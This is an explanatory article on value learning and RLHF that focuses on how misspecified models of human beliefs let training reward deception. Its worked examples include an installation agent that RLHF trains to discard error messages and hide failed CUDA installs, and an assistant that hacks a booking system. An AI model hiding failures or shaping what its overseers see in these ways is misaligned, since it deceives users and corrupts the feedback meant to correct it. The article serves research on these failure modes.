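# Modelling human beliefs about policies in value learning, and what happens when the model is wrong

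## How machines learn values from human behaviour, and why they need a model of the human

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to infer what a person values from what the person does, so that a machine can act on those values. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its goal would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a rough hand-written version will often produce behaviour that scores well without giving people what they wanted. Dragan (2024), in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, asks when a self-driving car may cross a double line. Californian law forbids it, but people sometimes want the car to do it.

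Behaviour is only evidence about a person's values. To infer values from behaviour, a learner has to assume something about how the person's values produce their behaviour, and that assumption is the human model. If the model is wrong, the inferred values can be wrong too, however much data the learner has.

### States, policies and returns

Suppose a household robot has the task of bringing a cup from the kitchen to a desk. At each moment the robot is in a state (in the kitchen, in the hallway, on the rug, at the desk or at its charger) and takes an action, such as stepping into the hallway. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, this robot's policy might be to leave the kitchen by the hallway 80% of the time and across the rug 20% of the time. A trajectory is the full sequence of states in one episode. This robot has three possible trajectories: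 kitchen, hallway, desk; kitchen, rug, desk; and kitchen, charger, charger, in which it does not deliver the cup.

Reward is the value of one state. Suppose the desk is worth 10 to the robot's owner, the hallway −1 because the robot gets in the way there, the rug −4 because the cup may spill, and the kitchen and charger 0. Return is the summed reward of a trajectory:

$$G(s_0,\dots,s_T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t)$$

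The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting (γ = 1), the hallway trajectory has a return of 9, the rug trajectory 6 and the charger trajectory 0. The return function maps each trajectory to its return. A policy's average return measures how good the policy is. For the 80/20 robot, this is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4. The optimal policy takes the hallway every time and gets 9.

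In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and the machine searches for a policy with a high average return. In value learning, the machine has to infer what the desk and the rug are worth, because only the owner knows, and probably not as numbers.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The owner could carry the cup to the desk themselves and let the learner look for rewards that explain the route. Inferring a reward function from demonstrated behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It suits tasks that people can do, such as parking a car, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it is poorly suited to a machine with many joints and a body nothing like a human one, because nobody can show such a machine how to move.

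People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Christiano and colleagues showed raters pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Raters took three to five seconds to answer. One neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their answers. A second learned a policy that earned high predicted reward, and this policy's behaviour supplied new clips for the raters to compare. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks they tried in Atari games and simulated robotics. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which no one had a reward function.

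The method then moved to language models. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, list ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems whose developers have used it or its variants. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes a form in which a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

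### The Boltzmann-rational human

Both kinds of data need a formula that connects rewards to behaviour. The usual one treats people as Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's scaled value. For a comparison between trajectories A and B this gives

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta G(A)}}{e^{\beta G(A)}+e^{\beta G(B)}}=\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(A)-G(B))\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

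The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their error rate approaches zero. With β = 0.2, the robot's owner would prefer the hallway trajectory to the rug trajectory 65% of the time, and to the charger trajectory 86% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. The formula is still standard; *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) applies it where the learner has to estimate the state.

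A demonstrator chooses among everything they could have done, so the sum in the denominator runs over all possible trajectories:

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta G(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{\beta G(\xi')}}$$

At β = 0.2 the owner would demonstrate the hallway route 58% of the time, the rug route 32%, and walking to the charger 10%. A widespread alternative applies the same idea to one action at a time:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

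Here Q* is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The two versions agree for the cup because the outcome depends only on the first step. In longer tasks they can differ.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe demonstrations, comparisons and several other kinds of behaviour with one formula. To apply it, the learner has to specify the set of options the person chose from and a rule that translates each option into something the robot might do. The rule takes some work to define for a spoken instruction or a press of the off switch, but in demonstrations and comparisons the options are already trajectories, so only the set differs. In a comparison the learner knows the set because it showed the person the two clips, but in a demonstration it has to guess what else the person could have done, and it may guess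 wrong. Jeon, Milli and Dragan also justify the formula's exponential form, on the grounds that it assumes the least else about the person among all the ways of choosing whose average reward is within a fixed margin of the best option's.

Inference is then a matter of Bayes' rule:

$$P(R\mid \text{choice})\propto P(\text{choice}\mid R)\,P(R)$$

Suppose the learner initially gives equal probability to the owner's true rewards and to an alternative in which the owner minds the rug no more than the hallway. A preference for the hallway clip has probability 0.65 under the true rewards and 0.50 under the alternative, so one such answer raises the probability of the true rewards from 50% to 56%, and five in a row raise it to 78%. The human model is the term P(choice | R). Without it, the learner could not infer anything about the rewards from the owner's answers.

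### One choice, several possible values

Economists face a version of this problem too. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) discusses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers another player a share of a sum of money. If the other player refuses the offer, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

In a version of the game with only two options, a proposer has $10, can offer $5 or $2, and offers $5. If they believe that the responder would certainly accept $5 and would accept $2 with probability 0.7, they expect to keep $5.60 on average from the low offer and $5 from the high one. A proposer who cares only about money would then offer $2, so the $5 offer is a sign of fairness. If they instead believe that the responder would accept $2 with probability 0.25, they expect to keep only $2 on average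 from the low offer. Even a proposer who cares only about money would then offer $5, so the choice no longer separates the greedy from the fair. Both pairs of probabilities come from belief functions that Manski uses. He also considers six types of proposer, combining two sets of values with three sets of beliefs. When they can choose from the full range of offers, four of the six offer exactly half.

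Here the proposer is uncertain about the responder's policy, which is the rule the responder uses to accept or refuse offers. To interpret the offer, an observer must therefore assume something about what the proposer believes about that policy.

Changing how the proposer turns wants into choices has a similar effect. Suppose the probability of acceptance is still 0.7. If the proposer chose by tossing a coin, the $5 offer tells us nothing about what they want. If they reliably pick the option they expect to like less, the offer shows that they are greedy. The second proposer is implausible, but behaviour alone cannot rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that for any policy and any reward function, some way of turning rewards into behaviour produces that policy from that reward function. One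 such way is for the person to ignore their rewards and follow the observed policy regardless. Some assumption about the human therefore has to come from outside the data.

A human model can be divided into values, beliefs and a choice rule. Values are the rewards or returns. Beliefs are what the person thinks is true, including what has happened and what would happen if they chose differently. The choice rule, for instance the Boltzmann formula, turns values and beliefs into behaviour. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) build simulated people from similar parts, with a utility function, a probability distribution over states of the world, a noise level and sometimes a bias towards the present. In one example, a person's route is consistent with heading for a noodle shop that is closed. The walk is evidence that they like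 noodles if they probably thought the shop was open, but not if they knew it was closed.

Human feedback can depend on beliefs about a robot's policy, even when the feedback is as simple as pressing an off switch. Jeon and colleagues interpret pressing the switch as a preference for the robot stopping over the trajectory it was going to execute. But the person does not know that trajectory, and presses the switch because of what they think the robot was about to do. If they feared the robot would hit a vase that it was in fact about to steer around, a learner using this interpretation would conclude that they dislike robots steering around vases.

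### What comparisons reveal when the rater sees everything

We assume for now that the human model is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much unlimited data of each kind would reveal about the reward function. The result for comparisons is encouraging. If raters see whole trajectories and choose between them by the Boltzmann formula with a known β, their choice probabilities determine the return function up to an additive constant.

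Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, who start their own analysis from this result, give the short reason for it. The function σ never takes the same value twice, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return:

$$G(A)-G(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}$$

At β = 0.2, the owner's 65% preference for the hallway over the rug implies a difference in return of 3, and the 86% preference for the hallway over the charger implies a difference of 9. Setting the charger's return to any number therefore determines the other two. Adding 100 to all three returns would not change the owner's choices. It would also raise the average return of every policy by 100, so the ranking of policies would stay the same and the learner could still find the best one.

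Comparisons between trajectories do not fully determine the rewards of single states. Suppose the desk's reward falls by two points to 8, while the hallway's and the rug's each rise by two, to 1 and −2. Every trajectory keeps the same return, so no comparison between trajectories could reveal the change. This is harmless in this house, but in a house where the robot could linger in the hallway, the robot would collect a reward there that the owner never meant to give.

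Noise in people's choices helps reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only that the hallway is better than the rug and the rug is better than the charger, which fits returns of 9, 6 and 0 and returns of 9, 8.9 and 0 equally well. A Boltzmann-rational rater makes mistakes more often when two options are close in return, so the mistake rate measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. Demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational person reveal somewhat less than comparisons, because they also leave open how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes, provided the average stays the same. Like comparisons, they are enough to find the optimal policy in a fixed environment.

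The comparison result holds only if the rater sees everything that matters, chooses according to the assumed formula, and answers enough questions about enough pairs.

### When the human model is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed human model and the real human. Collecting more data does not fix it, because the learner settles on the wrong answer and grows more confident in it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that misspecification is common in practice, since people's demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

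Even a small error in the assumed choice rule can distort what the learner infers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Suppose raters do this, but the learner uses the plain formula with β = 0.2. It then estimates a true gap in return of 9 as about 7.7, and a true gap of 100 as less than 15. The second estimate is so low because raters choose the better option at most 95% of the time, and the plain formula can match that rate only with a gap below 15.

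Accurate predictions of a person's behaviour are weak evidence that a model has their values right. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) stresses that people also choose based on what they expect to happen next. For example, a buyer picks a car partly for how well it will age. Similarly, a rater comparing short clips might favour the one that ends with the robot in the hallway, because they expect it to go to the desk next. A standard learner would then assign value to the hallway itself. The rater's expectation depends on which policy they think the robot is following.

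Other mistakes are about what has already happened. Dragan gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces the name on someone else's reservation with the user's. The user sees only that they have a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, which they would not have done had they known about the hack. The user's values and way of choosing are fine, but a learner that assumes they saw everything will count the hack as good. Lang and Forré cite a real case from 2017, in which raters watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They propose treating the reward as praise for the grasp the raters thought they saw. To do that, the learner needs a model of how people infer what happened from what they saw. That inference depends partly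 on their policy prior, which is the set of probabilities they gave, before seeing anything, to the policies the AI might follow.

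## From a prior over policies to a belief about what the AI did

The raters who rewarded the robot hand for a grasp it had not made were wrong about what it had done. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues describe how a person who reasoned ideally would infer what the AI did. The AI sees the true state of the world at each moment, but the person sees only an observation of it, such as a video frame or a line in a log. The person starts from a policy prior, applies Bayes' rule to each observation, and ends up with a probability for every possible trajectory.

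### What the person knows at the start

Suppose the owner of the cup robot sits at the desk facing away from the kitchen. They cannot see which route the robot takes, but they can listen for its wheels. The robot is silent 90% of the time when it takes the rug and 30% of the time when it takes the hallway. The owner thinks it follows one of two policies, each with probability 50%. Under the careful policy, it takes the hallway 80% of the time and the rug 20%. Under the hasty policy, it takes the hallway 20% of the time and the rug 80%.

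The person is unsure of the policy but knows how the rest of the world works. They know the probability of each starting state, P₀(s₀), the probability that an action in one state leads to another, P(s′ | s, a), and the probability that a state produces a given observation, P_O(o | s). They do not see the actions. Combined with the policy prior B(π), these probabilities cover every possible course of events:

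$$B(\pi,\vec s,\vec a,\vec o)=B(\pi)\,P_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\prod_{t=0}^{T}P_O(o_t\mid s_t)$$

This is a Bayesian network, a probability model in which each quantity depends directly on only a few others. An action depends on the policy and the current state, a new state depends on the previous state and the action, and an observation depends only on the current state. The same policy produces all the actions in an episode, so evidence about the first action also changes what the person expects of later ones.

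### One step of the update

At time t the person has a joint belief about the policy and the states so far. Then a new observation arrives. In their Proposition C.1, Lang and colleagues prove that the new belief is

$$B(s_{0:t+1},\pi\mid o_{0:t+1})\;\propto\;P_O(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\Big[\sum_{a}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\,\pi(a\mid s_t)\Big]B(s_{0:t},\pi\mid o_{0:t})$$

The last factor in the formula is the person's old belief. The sum in square brackets is the probability that this policy takes the agent from its current state to the new one. It runs over all the actions because the person did not see which one the agent took, and several actions may lead to the same state. The first factor is the probability that the new state would produce what the person has just observed. The sign ∝ means that the products still need scaling to add up to 1.

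The proof uses Bayes' rule and two facts about the network. Given the current state, the person's observation does not depend on the policy or the earlier states, so its probability is P_O. Given the policy and the current state, the next action does not depend on the earlier history, so its probability is π.

The owner knows that the robot starts in the kitchen, so they begin with 50% for each policy. The robot sets off and they hear nothing:

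| Policy | Route | Prior for the policy | Chance it takes this route | Chance of silence | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Hallway | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 20% |
| Careful | Rug | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Hasty | Hallway | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Hasty | Rug | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 60% |

Hearing nothing makes the owner think it more likely that the robot crossed the rug, and therefore that it follows the hasty policy, whose probability rises from 50% to 65%. If the robot goes back for a second cup in the same episode, the owner puts the probability that it crosses the rug at 59% before hearing anything, compared with 50% on the first trip. The update has to track the policy as well as the states to keep this information.

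### Summing out the policy

To judge what happened, the person needs only the trajectory. They add up its probability over all the policies that could have produced it:

$$B(\vec s\mid\vec o)=\int B(\vec s,\pi\mid\vec o)\,d\pi$$

The formula has an integral because there are infinitely many possible policies. The owner in the example considers only two, so they can simply add the probabilities, which gives 20% + 5% = 25% for the hallway and 15% + 60% = 75% for the rug.

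There is a shorter way to the same answer. The observations depend on the policy only through the states, so the person can average over policies first and apply Bayes' rule once:

$$B(\vec s\mid\vec o)\propto P_O(\vec o\mid\vec s)\,B(\vec s),\qquad B(\vec s)=\int B(\pi)\,P^{\pi}(\vec s)\,d\pi$$

Here P^π(s⃗) is the probability that policy π produces the trajectory. The policy prior therefore affects the final belief only through the average probability it gives each trajectory. Someone certain that the robot tossed a fair coin at the kitchen door would, like the owner, start at 50% for each route and end at 75% for the rug. Their priors over trajectories differ in longer episodes. The person certain of the coin toss gives two trips in a row over the rug a prior probability of 25%, while the owner gives them 34%.

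A policy prior can even affect beliefs about things the AI does not control, such as the state it started in. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in state a or state b, which look the same to the human. From b it always moves to c, but from a it can choose b or c. The human sees the ambiguous state followed by c. If both starts are equally likely and the human thinks that an agent in a would choose c half the time, their probability that it started in b is 2/3. If they think it would almost never choose c, that probability is close to 1.

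### The belief matrix

A belief matrix has one row for each possible sequence of observations and one column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability the person gives that trajectory after those observations, so every row adds up to 1. For the owner at the desk, who knows that the cup arrived, it looks like this:

| What the owner hears | Hallway trajectory | Rug trajectory |
|---|---|---|
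| Silence | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wheels | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Multiplying a row by the returns of the trajectories gives the return the person expects. The hallway trajectory is worth 9 and the rug trajectory 6, so the owner expects 6.75 after silence and about 8.6 after hearing wheels. Lang and colleagues put these expected returns into the Boltzmann formula in place of the true ones:

$$P(\vec o\succ\vec o')=\sigma\big(\beta\,[(\mathbf B G)(\vec o)-(\mathbf B G)(\vec o')]\big),\qquad (\mathbf B G)(\vec o)=\sum_{\vec s}B(\vec s\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s)$$

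With β = 0.2, the owner would prefer a delivery with audible wheels to a silent one 59% of the time, whichever routes the robot took.

Because the matrix is fixed, the rater in this model cannot learn between episodes. They interpret the same observations the same way every time, as if each clip came from a robot they had never seen before. If all the clips in a long rating session came from one robot, a Bayesian rater would carry what they learned about its policy from one clip to the next, and the rows of the matrix would change.

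### What a person would have to know and do

A person reasoning this way would need a correct model of the environment and of their own observations. An owner who wrongly thought the robot was as noisy on the rug as in the hallway would learn nothing from silence and stay at 50%. Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on the agent's actions. This excludes, for instance, an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing.

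The prior would have to cover every policy the AI might follow. A policy with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the person sees. The owner in the example considered only policies that deliver the cup. If the robot went to its charger instead and no cup arrived, applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero, so the owner's belief would be undefined.

Updating is also difficult, because the person would need a probability for every possible trajectory. An agent that can move between ten states has up to 10²⁰ possible trajectories over twenty moves from a known start. Lang and Forré call it unrealistic that people form beliefs over entire state sequences, so they model beliefs about a smaller number of features instead.

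Lang and colleagues describe their assumptions about the human as generous, which makes the Bayesian model useful for finding problems that better reasoning would not fix. Their main theorems require only that each row of the belief matrix be a probability distribution, which the person could have reached by Bayes' rule, habit or guessing. The Bayesian model also explains where a row comes from, and so which of the person's assumptions would change it.

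Even an ideal reasoner can lack evidence. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, a co-author of the paper, gives the example of a robot that goes into a room without a camera. The person has a perfectly calibrated prior over what the robot does there. If they receive no information from the room, their belief is the same whatever the robot does, so their feedback cannot depend on whether it did good or bad work.

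Lang and colleagues prove that if an ideal Bayesian knows the exact policy, their expected return, averaged over many episodes, equals the policy's true average return. An owner who knew that the robot was careful, but could neither see nor hear it, would expect 8.4 from every delivery, which is the correct average even though each delivery is worth 9 or 6. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic too. The policy also isn't settled during training. As Filan points out, people rate the robot before it is fully trained, and the policy that training produces depends partly on the beliefs behind their ratings.

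### Suspicion about a silent log

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer. After installing a driver for an Nvidia graphics card, it can go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. It has three options at this point:

- It can stop.
- It can install CUDA openly, in which case the log records either a success or an error.
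- It can install CUDA with an extra instruction that throws error messages away, in which case the log records a success but not a failure.

The user sees only the log. If the log ends after the driver installation, either the agent stopped there or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The user's suspicion is the probability they give to the hidden failure. Lang and colleagues treat this probability as a free parameter and do not derive it from a prior over policies, so the calculation that follows is not theirs.

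Suppose that, averaged over policies, the user expects the agent to install CUDA openly 60% of the time, stop 20% of the time and use the hidden installation 20% of the time. Suppose also that the installation fails half the time, whether or not the agent hides errors. Before reading the log, the user gives stopping a probability of 20% and a hidden failure 10%. Only these two lead to a log that ends after the driver, so on seeing that log the user's suspicion is 10/(20 + 10), or 1/3. The same method fills in the rest of the belief matrix:

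| Log after the driver's success message | Stopped | Open failure | Hidden failure | Open success | Hidden success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CUDA success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

More generally, let k be the prior odds of hiding against stopping, and let f be the probability that the installation fails. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while a hidden installation leaves one only when it fails, so

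$$\frac{P(\text{hidden failure}\mid\text{silent log})}{P(\text{stopped}\mid\text{silent log})}=kf,\qquad \text{suspicion}=\frac{kf}{1+kf}$$

With f = 1/2, the posterior odds are k/2. A user who thinks hiding and stopping are equally likely has k = 1 and a suspicion of 1/3, while a user who thinks hiding is twice as likely as stopping has k = 2 and a suspicion of 1/2. The rewards determine how much suspicion is needed to discourage hiding.

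The probability of an open installation does not appear in the formula, because an open installation would have left a message. A user who expects the agent to install CUDA openly 98% of the time, and divides the other 2% equally between stopping and hiding, would still have a suspicion of 1/3 on seeing a silent log.

If the user thinks installations fail only 10% of the time, then with k = 1 their suspicion falls to 1/11, or about 9%. So two users with the same opinion of the agent can read the same log differently if they disagree about how often installations fail.

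The full example has eight trajectories and five different logs, because the agent can also skip the driver. Installing CUDA without the driver always fails, so an empty log means that the agent either stopped at once or hid a certain failure, and the posterior odds of hiding are k instead of k/2. With k = 1 at both points, suspicion is 1/2 after an empty log and 1/3 after a log that ends with the driver. Lang and colleagues set the two suspicions equal to keep the algebra short, and report that the agent's behaviour is not fundamentally different when they differ. For a Bayesian user, the suspicions would be equal only if the prior odds of hiding were twice as high after the driver as before it.

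## What the learner infers when it ignores the human's beliefs

The user in the installation example sees only a log and judges the agent by what they believe happened. Standard RLHF ignores that belief. Its usual formula compares true returns, so it treats each answer as a comparison of what the agent actually did, as though the user had watched every step. This default model of the user's beliefs is badly wrong when the user sees only a log.

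### The observation return

Suppose a given trajectory s⃗ always produces the same observations, O(s⃗). The person's choices then depend, as before, on the difference between the returns they expect after each set of observations. The learner tries to explain the same answers with a return function G̃ that applies directly to trajectories. Each choice probability fits only one difference in return, so the two differences must agree:

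$$\tilde G(\vec s)-\tilde G(\vec s\,')=(\mathbf B G)(O(\vec s))-(\mathbf B G)(O(\vec s\,'))$$

With unlimited comparisons, the learner therefore infers the following function, up to an additive constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=(\mathbf B G)(O(\vec s))=\sum_{\vec s\,'}B(\vec s\,'\mid O(\vec s))\,G(\vec s\,')$$

Lang and colleagues call this the observation return function. It gives the return that the person expects after seeing the observable part of the trajectory. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average observation return, J_obs, when it should maximise the average true return, J.

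Trajectories that look the same have the same observation return, even if one is much worse. If the owner of the cup robot wears headphones and gives each route a probability of 50%, they expect a return of 7.5 from every delivery. The learner infers that both routes are worth 7.5, so the robot has no reason to stay off the rug. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. They also cite work in which language models misled human raters.

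The derivation assumes that observations are deterministic. If the robot's wheels are only sometimes audible, the learner sees an average of several choice probabilities for each pair of routes, and applying the inverse of σ to that average does not give the average of the expected returns. The derivation also assumes the learner can assign any return to any trajectory, which a reward model that sums the rewards of individual states cannot always do. Direct preference optimisation does not avoid the problem because, as Lang and colleagues point out, it also maximises whatever implicit reward best matches the person's judgements.

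### Looking better and being worse

The observation return can miss the true return in either direction. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error for each trajectory:

$$E^+(\vec s)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)-G(\vec s)),\qquad E^-(\vec s)=\max(0,\;G(\vec s)-G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s))$$

Averaging these over the trajectories that a policy produces gives the policy's own two errors, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻.

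A policy shows **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. The person overestimates such a policy more, and training rewards it for that. An agent might do something harmful out of view that later allows a visible success, such as stealing money and then depositing it. It might also turn a camera away or change what a program logs. Lang and colleagues base the term on a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which does not require the agent to intend the false belief.

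A policy shows **overjustification** relative to a reference policy if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true return. The person underestimates the policy less, but would not have chosen to give up return for this. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who has an hour a week with their advisor. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on next steps. If they spend the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but the meeting is less useful. The name comes from a finding in psychology that people can come to depend on external rewards to keep working at a task.

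Theorem 4.5 in the paper connects these definitions to RLHF. If observations are deterministic, a policy that maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that does not maximise J_obs.

The proof is short. On any trajectory at least one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

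$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. Since Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ equals J_obs − J, the selected policy must also have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. A higher Ē⁺ with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ with a lower J is overjustification.

The theorem does not quantify the lost return, and it does not imply that the selected policy looks better than it is. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has four options. The human cannot tell A from B or C from D, and considers the two options in each pair equally likely. If A is worth 4, B −20, C 3 and D 2, and choosing D occasionally leads to B, the human expects −8 on seeing A or B and 2.5 on seeing C or D. RLHF therefore selects C, whose true value is higher than the human expects but lower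 than A's.

### When hiding errors pays

In the installation example, the driver is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation 10 and a failed one −5. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the user dislikes it. The agent's return is therefore 1 if it stops after the driver, 11 if CUDA succeeds, −4 if CUDA fails openly and −4 − r if it fails silently.

Let q be the user's suspicion when the log ends after the driver. The return they expect from this silent log is

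$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\,(-4-r)=1-q\,(5+r)$$

Suppose that r = 1, that installations succeed half the time, and that the user has the suspicion of 1/3 that followed from thinking hiding and stopping equally likely. They then expect −1 from a silent log. The agent's three options compare as follows:

| After installing the driver, the agent | True average return | Average observation return |
|---|---|---|
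| Stops | 1 | −1 |
| Installs CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 5 |

The user would be best off with an open installation, but RLHF selects the hidden one. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 2.

Open and hidden installations differ only when CUDA fails. An open failure is certain to look like −4. A hidden failure produces a silent log, which the user partly credits to an agent that sensibly stopped. Hiding therefore pays whenever 1 − q(5 + r) is greater than −4, or

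$$q<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

For r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so a user who thinks a silent log conceals a failure four times out of five still trains the agent to conceal failures. The threshold falls as the user minds hidden failures more, reaching 1/2 at r = 5. At r = 0 the user does not mind hidden failures, and the agent gains by hiding them unless the user is certain that a silent log conceals one.

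Lang and colleagues checked this in simulation. They took a synthetic user's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of the example's eight trajectories, used a standard learner to fit a reward to each state, and computed the best policy for those rewards. As they varied r and the user's suspicion, the policy switched from hiding to open installation exactly where the formula predicts.

For a Bayesian user, the threshold translates into a condition on the policy prior. The odds of a hidden failure after a silent log are kf, where k is the prior odds of hiding against stopping and f is the probability that an installation fails. A suspicion of 5/(5 + r) corresponds to odds of 5/r, so RLHF selects the open installation only if

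$$k>\frac{5}{r f}$$

With r = 1 and f = 1/2, the user must think, before seeing the log, that hiding is more than ten times as likely as stopping. If only one installation in ten fails, they must think it more than fifty times as likely. The required ratio rises as the software becomes more reliable.

### When suspicion backfires

Being as suspicious as possible works for the user only while CUDA is worth installing, which with these rewards means a success rate above 1/3. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, an open attempt has a true average return of −2.5, so the agent should stop after the driver and take its return of 1.

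With r = 1, a user whose suspicion is 0.9 expects a return of −4.4 when the log is silent, so stopping looks worse to them than an open attempt at −2.5, and RLHF selects the open attempt. The agent then runs an installation that fails nine times out of ten, and the only benefit is that the user can see it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, because the average underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

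Suspicion below 5/6 doesn't help, because RLHF then selects the hidden installation, whose true average return is −3.4. RLHF doesn't select stopping at any level of suspicion. A hidden installation that fails leaves the same log as stopping, and one that succeeds leaves a much better log, so hiding looks better than stopping whenever success is possible.

In Lang and colleagues' second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. By default the NumPy installation logs only errors, so silence means either that it succeeded or that the agent never tried. Success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and a long log that would prove success subtracts 1. If the installation works half the time, installing with the default log is the best choice. But if the user thinks silence means success with a probability above 30%, RLHF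 selects skipping NumPy and letting the user assume it is installed. Below 30%, it selects the long log. In the simulations this threshold held in all but four cases.

An agent can also lose return by hiding a bad start or revealing a good one. In the earlier example, the agent starts in state a or b, which look the same to the human, and can go from a to c either directly or through b. The extra step through b reveals that the agent started in a. If a is terrible and b is mildly good, the agent should go through b for the reward there, but RLHF can select the direct route because the human may then think that the episode began in b. If a is wonderful and b is mildly bad, RLHF can select the route through b, which lowers the return but shows the human that the agent started in a.

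### What knowing the policy would fix

An ideal Bayesian who knows the agent's exact policy is, as noted earlier, right on average. The proof of this result, Lang and colleagues' Proposition D.1, averages the person's beliefs over everything they might see:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\sum_{\vec o}P^\pi(\vec o)\sum_{\vec s}P^\pi(\vec s\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s}P^\pi(\vec s)\,G(\vec s)=J(\pi)$$

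The inner sum is the return the person expects after observations o⃗. The person's beliefs are the true conditional probabilities, so weighting these beliefs by how often each observation occurs gives the true probabilities of the trajectories.

Suppose the agent installs CUDA openly 60% of the time, stops 20% of the time and hides errors 20% of the time, just as the user expected, with r = 1 and a success rate of 1/2. The user's suspicion of 1/3 is then correct. They underestimate the return from stopping by 2 and overestimate the return from hiding by 2. Because the agent does both equally often, these errors cancel, and the average observation return and the average true return are both 2.9.

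A learner that uses these answers to improve the policy assigns 5 to hiding, 3.5 to an open installation and −1 to stopping, so training moves the agent towards always hiding errors. A user who still has the old policy in mind now believes the average return is 5, when it is actually 3. Their policy prior, which was accurate for the original agent, is wrong for the trained one. If they knew the new policy, their suspicion would be 1 and they would correctly expect 3.

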